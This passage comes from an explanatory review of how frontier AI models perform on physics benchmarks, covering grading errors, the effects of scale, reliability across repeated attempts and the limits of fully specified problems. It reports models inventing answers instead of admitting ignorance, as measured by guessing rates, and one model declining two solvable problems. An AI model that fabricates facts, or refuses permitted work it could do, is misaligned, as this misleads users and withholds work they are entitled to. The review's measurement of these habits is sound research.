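Nobody reviewed the 252 accepted answers, which is the most important limit on what the results show about derivations. Some of those answers may have been right for the wrong reasons, like the solutions with miracle steps that Mang and colleagues found. In the other two tests, experts reviewed all the questions but judged the model by its final answers. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* therefore shows that GPT-5.6 Sol reaches the right result much more often than its published scores implied, but not that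 its derivations are sound.

### Rereading the earlier results

In 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 36.9 per cent on PHYBench, while 81 physics students from Peking University averaged 61.9 per cent. Fifty of the students were gold medallists in the Chinese Physics Olympiad. Qiu and colleagues took these scores as showing a clear gap between models and human experts.

The gap would disappear if the grader had rejected 40 per cent of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct answers and none of the students', since 36.9/0.6 = 61.5. An error rate that high is possible, because in the audit PHYBench's grader accepted GPT-5.6 Sol's answers to 44 questions and wrongly rejected 40, or 48 per cent of the 84. But the rate may depend heavily on how a model writes its formulas. Before the corrections, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 26.5 per cent on PHYBench and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 46.5, but afterwards both scored about 90. The grader's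 error rate for one model therefore may not hold for another, and only regrading Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers could show how large the gap was. Outsiders would find that difficult, because reference solutions are public for only 100 of the 500 problems, and the Yale team asked for the rest but didn't get them.

Another PHYBench finding is more likely to hold because it doesn't rely on the final score. Qiu and colleagues looked for the first mistake in solutions to 50 problems. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, 9 per cent of first mistakes were misreadings of the situation and about 5 per cent were errors in manipulating equations. The other 86 per cent came from introducing a new equation that wasn't valid, for example by assuming that angular momentum is conserved when a magnetic field exerts a torque. This suggests that choosing and applying laws was harder for these models than algebra.

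The PRISM-Physics results need more caution. GPT-5 scored 29.4 per cent on final answers and 54.1 per cent on steps, which Zhao and colleagues interpreted as evidence of persistent failures in reasoning. But in the audit, the test rejected 74 answers by GPT-5.6 Sol, and none of them was a model error. GPT-5 is an older model and surely made some real mistakes, but the scores can't show how many. The breakdown of errors by type has the same problem. Zhao and colleagues had a language model explain why the rejected steps were wrong, and told it that the scoring had already identified the errors. If a rejected step was correct, the model had to explain an error that didn't exist.

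Grading errors can't explain all the failures in derivation. They don't affect the First Proof results, where experts read the proofs. A grading error is also unlikely when the wrong answer is exactly what a particular mistake would produce, as in Ran and colleagues' example of colliding balls. In some of the 45 questions that GPT-5.6 Sol kept failing after the corrections, the model clearly misapplied a correct law. Tests of two-hop recall usually ask for a name or a number, which leaves less room for disputes about equivalent formulas.

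Comparisons between separate sets of recall and application questions are less reliable. In STEMVerse, for example, some of the drop from "remember" to "apply" questions could be due to worse answer keys for the "apply" questions. Checking this would require an audit of both sets, including the answers that the graders accepted.

Newer scores won't settle the old comparisons, because the tests are changing. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* now lists the original CritPt and HLE as legacy evaluations. The firm's main index instead uses HLE-Diamond and a hard subset of CritPt's second version.

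## Whether scale closes the gap

Correcting the tests raises nearly every model's score but leaves large differences between models. People often attribute these differences to scale, which can refer to four things. Developers can train a model with more parameters on more text, or add reinforcement learning on problems that require reasoning. Users can let the finished model do more computation per answer, through a longer chain of thought or repeated attempts, and can give it tools such as web search.

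New commercial models usually change several of these at once, so we can rarely tell from a better score which change helped. A few comparisons come close to changing just one.

### Larger models and models trained to reason

Chung, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Physics Benchmark (TPBench)*, tested ten models on 57 problems at five levels of difficulty. Models had to give each answer as a short Python function, and a program compared its output with that of an expert's function. Each research-level problem was a single difficult step from the kind of calculation physicists publish. The table shows the average accuracy of six models over five attempts at each level except the easiest.

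| Model | Undergraduate | Easy graduate | Graduate | Research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18% | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 52% | 11% | 4% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 40% | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 42% | 24% | 4% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 80% | 29% | 11% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 98% | 76% | 49% | 7% |

The two Llama models belong to the same family, as do the two Qwen models, so size is the main difference within each pair. Having about ten times as many parameters helped with easier problems, just as Khandelwal and Pavlick found a smaller compositionality gap in larger models. But it hardly helped with graduate problems. All four models are small or old by today's standards, so these results are weak evidence of what more parameters would do for a current one.

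DeepSeek-V3 is the base model for R1, so comparing them holds size and pretraining roughly constant. R1 solved more than four times as many graduate problems as V3. It also writes much more before it answers, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of reinforcement learning from that of extra computation. With five tries at each graduate problem, V3 solved only 21 per cent of them at least once, so extra attempts alone didn't produce the same gain.

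The cleanest tests of the effect of computation per answer varied how much a single model could reason, as Ma and Hewitt did with GPT-OSS-20B. These tests mostly measured recall, so they can't show how much a longer chain of thought helps a model derive a conclusion.

Chung and colleagues also encouraged models to check their algebra in Python, but this barely improved the results. Models in early 2025 were much worse at using tools than today's agents, so the result may not hold now.

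### Fifty unpublished problems

TheoPhysEval, released in October 2026, isolates one tool, web search. Chandra and colleagues asked physicists for the hardest problems in their own fields. Each problem needed a known answer that was easy to check, hard to guess and not publicly available. Contributors sometimes used unpublished research notes, but more often they changed the conditions of a problem from one of their recent papers. A typical problem would take a world expert up to about a day without AI. The team kept problems that AI could solve, so the collection isn't selected to make models fail.

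To avoid disputes over equivalent formulas, the agents had to give numbers. One problem comes from simulations of a fluid whose layers slide past each other. The simulation includes a friction term that keeps the total kinetic energy constant, and the solver has to find how one part of it, α, changes over time. Let b be the square of the shear rate times the share of kinetic energy in motion across the layers. The equations of motion then reduce to

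dα/dt = b − 2α² and db/dt = −2αb,

which have the solution

α(t) = (C₀ + ct)/(1 + 2C₀t + ct²), with c = C₁ + 2C₀².

Here C₀ and C₁ are the initial values of α and its rate of change. The prompt sets them to 0.75 and 0.25 and asks for α at t = 2, which is 3.5/9.5, or 0.368. A solver who dropped the factor of 2 in c would get 0.328, so the mistake is visible in the answer.

The agents had eight hours for most problems. The table gives the number of problems solved and the total text each agent wrote when it could search.

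| Agent's model | With web search | Without web search | Tokens written with search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 | 46 | 0.9 million |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | 46 | 7.2 million |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 31 | 5.8 million |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 | 25 | 23.0 million |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 | 26 | 9.7 million |

DeepSeek's agent wrote 25 times as much as Astra and solved little more than half as many problems, so writing more text doesn't make up for a weaker model. But token counts are only a rough guide to computation, because some models do more calculation for each token. The agents also differ in training and in the software that connects them to their tools, so no one kind of scale can be said to explain the differences between the rows.

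Differences within a row are easier to interpret. With web access, models solved 0.6 more problems on average, although many problems need detailed formulas from papers not included in the prompts. For one problem about black holes, Chandra and colleagues say a human would need the background paper just to understand the notation. They infer that the models have memorised large parts of the physics literature.

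That is plausible, but an agent without web search could also derive a missing formula from scratch. The scores don't distinguish the two, but asking the agents for the formulas directly would help. If the inference is right, better recall is one reason the derivations succeed. Some contributors had used AI tools to solve their own problems, so Chandra and colleagues can't rule out that a few answers leaked.

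Each agent also took the test only once under each condition. An agent with a 50% chance of solving each problem would typically vary by about 3.5 problems from run to run, so most of the differences within rows could be luck. GLM 5.3 did better without search largely because it made its sign error in the linked problems during the run with search. Opus 5.5 scored 46 both times but didn't fail the same problems. With search, it repeatedly hit its output limit on a problem that it solved without search.

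### When the model was right and the expert was wrong

Kagan-Kans (2026) reports in *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* that Astra's initial score was lower, at nearly 90 per cent of the problems. The researchers gave Astra the experts' solutions and asked where it had gone wrong. It replied that the mistakes were in the experts' solutions. The experts checked and corrected their work, and in each of these cases Astra's original answer was right.

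Andreas Karch of the University of Texas at Austin had written one of the faulty solutions. He now has Astra check about one of his old papers a day for errors, and told Kagan-Kans that it has comments on nearly all of them. OpenAI gives him a free subscription.

These corrections are good evidence that Astra can find errors in expert derivations. But the experts rechecked answers that Astra had disputed, so a mistake that Astra and an expert both made could remain in the answer key. After the runs, the researchers found two prompts that didn't fully specify their conventions and accepted the alternatives that agents had used.

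With web search, Astra missed only one problem, which was to find a differential equation that would produce a given curve. No agent solved it. The intended solution depends on a strained reading of the prompt, and Kagan-Kans calls the problem something of a trick question.

In February 2025, OpenAI's o1 had the best average on TPBench's 11 research-level problems, at 18 per cent. Astra scored 98 per cent on TheoPhysEval 20 months later, for less than $3 per problem. The problems are different, but TheoPhysEval's seem harder, since a good graduate student could have done most of TPBench's. Astra could also search the web and run programs, so the improvement comes from some mixture of all four kinds of scale.

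Like the Yale audit, TheoPhysEval grades only final answers, so its scores don't show that every derivation was sound.

### Weaker models on the corrected tests

The Yale team's *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* includes three open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The table shows their average accuracy over four attempts on corrected versions of three expert-written tests.

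| Model | Tools | HLE-Physics | CMT-Benchmark | CritPt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | None | 38.8% | 54.6% | 28.2% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | Yes, including web search | 51.1% | 60.7% | 40.3% |
| Kimi K3 | Yes, including web search | 72.8% | 84.2% | 66.7% |

With tools, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 87.5 per cent on the CritPt questions. Weaker models still fail most of them, so bad grading can't fully explain low scores.

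The gap between Qwen and GLM may come partly from the tools that only GLM had. But Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 54.6 per cent on CritPt without tools, well ahead of GLM-5.3-Flash, so tools don't determine the whole ranking. Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3-Flash both had tools, but different companies trained them, so comparing their scores doesn't isolate the effect of size either.

The original CritPt test made the models look more alike. Kimi K3 led Qwen by 18 points before the corrections and by 38 points afterwards. The two versions differ in their questions and grading, but a wider gap makes sense because a grader that rejects correct answers lowers a strong model's score more than a weak model's, since the strong model gives more correct answers.

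### Failing questions it can solve

A model's average accuracy, mean@4, is usually lower than pass@4, the share of questions it solves at least once in four attempts. The difference makes it possible to divide up its wrong attempts:

1 − mean@4 = (1 − pass@4) + (pass@4 − mean@4).

The part in the first brackets comes from questions the model never solved, and the rest comes from failed attempts at questions it solved at least once. On the corrected CritPt, the figures are:

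| Model | All wrong attempts | On questions it never solved | On questions it solved at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 71.8% | 55.6% | 16.2% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 59.7% | 37.0% | 22.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% | 18.5% | 14.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.5% | 5.6% | 6.9% |

The share of questions never solved falls tenfold from Qwen to GPT-5.6 Sol, but failures on questions a model solves at least once fall by little more than half. These failures make up 23 per cent of Qwen's wrong attempts and 56 per cent of GPT-5.6 Sol's. The division between the two kinds of failure is rough, since there are only 54 questions and a model might solve a "never solved" question on its fifth attempt. Even so, reliability seems to improve more slowly than the range of problems a model can solve.

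This matters because most people ask once. Someone who collects four answers still has to work out which is right. Errors also compound over a project, as they do over the steps of a derivation. If a project needs ten independent calculations and nobody checks them, an 87.5 per cent success rate gives a 26 per cent chance that all ten are right. Astra's 98 per cent success rate on TheoPhysEval would give an 82 per cent chance.

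### Choosing what to calculate

Someone has already chosen the question for every problem in these tests. Chandra and colleagues point out that a physicist first has to build a theory, find a worthwhile question about it and turn that question into a calculation. If the calculation proves too hard, a good researcher looks for a simpler problem that is still interesting. In their experience, current agents are bad at changing direction like this, and when asked to suggest new problems, they tend to focus on details that people find uninteresting. The researchers say they can't quantify these observations and that others may have had different experiences.

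The Yale team ran a test closer to research, giving several open problems in theoretical physics to systems built on GPT models. Similar systems had succeeded on open problems in mathematics, but these made much less progress and fully solved none. The result is hard to judge because the team doesn't name the problems or say how hard they were. Mathematics also has many precisely stated open questions, and even the AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis settled one that a person had posed in 1859.

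Writing a problem with one checkable answer can remove some of the judgement that a derivation needs. TheoPhysEval added numerical values to its prompts, and the Yale experts wrote missing assumptions into theirs. Chung and colleagues note that in ordinary research, physicists often don't state the range in which a formula holds or estimate the error in an approximation. Someone using the formula then has to decide whether it applies. Doing very well on fully specified problems doesn't show that a model would make this decision correctly.

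### Guessing when a fact is unknown

A derivation can also go wrong because a model invents a constant or formula that it can't recall. Artificial Analysis measures a related habit with AA-Omniscience, a test of factual questions on many subjects. The firm looks at the questions a model doesn't answer correctly and calculates how often it guessed instead of admitting that it didn't know:

guessing rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + questions declined).

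The firm calls this the hallucination rate. The figures below come from the same version of the test, with each model at its highest reasoning setting. The first four are from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), and the last two from its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

| Model | Guessing rate |
|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 11% |
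| Claude Opus 5.5 | 50% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 50% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 55% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 59% |

The rate of 59 per cent leaves out the questions the model answers correctly, so it isn't the share of all answers that are wrong. GPT-6.2 Astra answered more questions correctly than any model except Claude Fable 5.2.

In an earlier version of the test, the model that answered more questions correctly also guessed more often instead of declining. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reports that in September Argon answered 50 per cent of the questions correctly and gave wrong answers to 15 per cent of the rest instead of declining. GPT-6 Astra answered 63 per cent correctly and gave wrong answers to 51 per cent of the rest. Out of 100 questions, Argon would therefore get about 8 wrong and decline 42, while Astra would get about 19 wrong and decline 18. Their overall scores were almost equal,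 at 42 and 43, because Astra's additional wrong answers cancelled out much of its lead in correct ones.

Newer models don't necessarily guess less. Gemini 4 Carbon answered 10 percentage points more questions correctly than Argon, but its guessing rate was nearly three times as high. The rate also rose from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra, although the newer model did better on the firm's overall index. Training probably has a large influence on when a model declines to answer, but we can't tell from these scores which part of training matters.

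The test consists of single-fact questions, so it doesn't measure how often models guess partway through a derivation. A model can also err by declining too readily, as GPT-6 Astra did when it rejected two solvable TheoPhysEval problems.

### A passing limit or a lasting one

This progress could mean that the gap between recall and derivation was temporary. About six months before TheoPhysEval's results became widely known, Suvrat Raju, one of its coordinators, gave a frontier model a physics problem he had solved but not published, and it failed. In September 2026, the leading models scored about 60 per cent in preliminary results for the new test. Models were close to the maximum score on the finished test before its release. Raju told Kagan-Kans that there would be no second version, because the contributors had already supplied the hardest well-defined calculations they could.

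Physicists' accounts of their own work also support this. Juan Maldacena, a leading theorist, told Kagan-Kans that many physicists now use AI for calculations that might once have been too long. Another physicist said that Claude Opus 5.5 took ten hours to reproduce the core of his PhD thesis, which had taken him a year and 500 pages of hand calculations. This is weaker evidence of derivation than solving an unpublished problem, since the model may have seen the thesis or papers based on it.

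In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly but see a "growing chasm" between its performance on tasks with easily verified results and on open-ended ones. In their first tests of whether agents could do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers firmly rejected the papers that frontier agents produced.

Such a difference is plausible, because developers can reward good work in training much more easily when a program can check the answer. But the rejected papers are limited evidence about derivations, since a research paper can fail because of a dull question, a badly designed experiment or poor writing even if all the mathematics is right. The study is also from July 2026, before GPT-6 Astra came out.

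Other results don't fit neatly into a division between verifiable and open-ended tasks. In First Proof, experts had to read every proof, yet the systems improved greatly between June and October. In Zhang's invented worlds, most predictions had definite answers, but frontier models of early 2026 often got them wrong when the laws were unfamiliar. A model's familiarity with the material may therefore matter as well as how easily its answers can be verified.

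For well-posed physics problems with definite answers, the evidence suggests that the gap was mostly temporary, at least for the strongest models. Nobody has comparably measured how well models decide which problem to solve or whether an approximation is good enough. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat their open-ended tests regularly with newer models and better supporting software, which should show whether the difference they see is growing.
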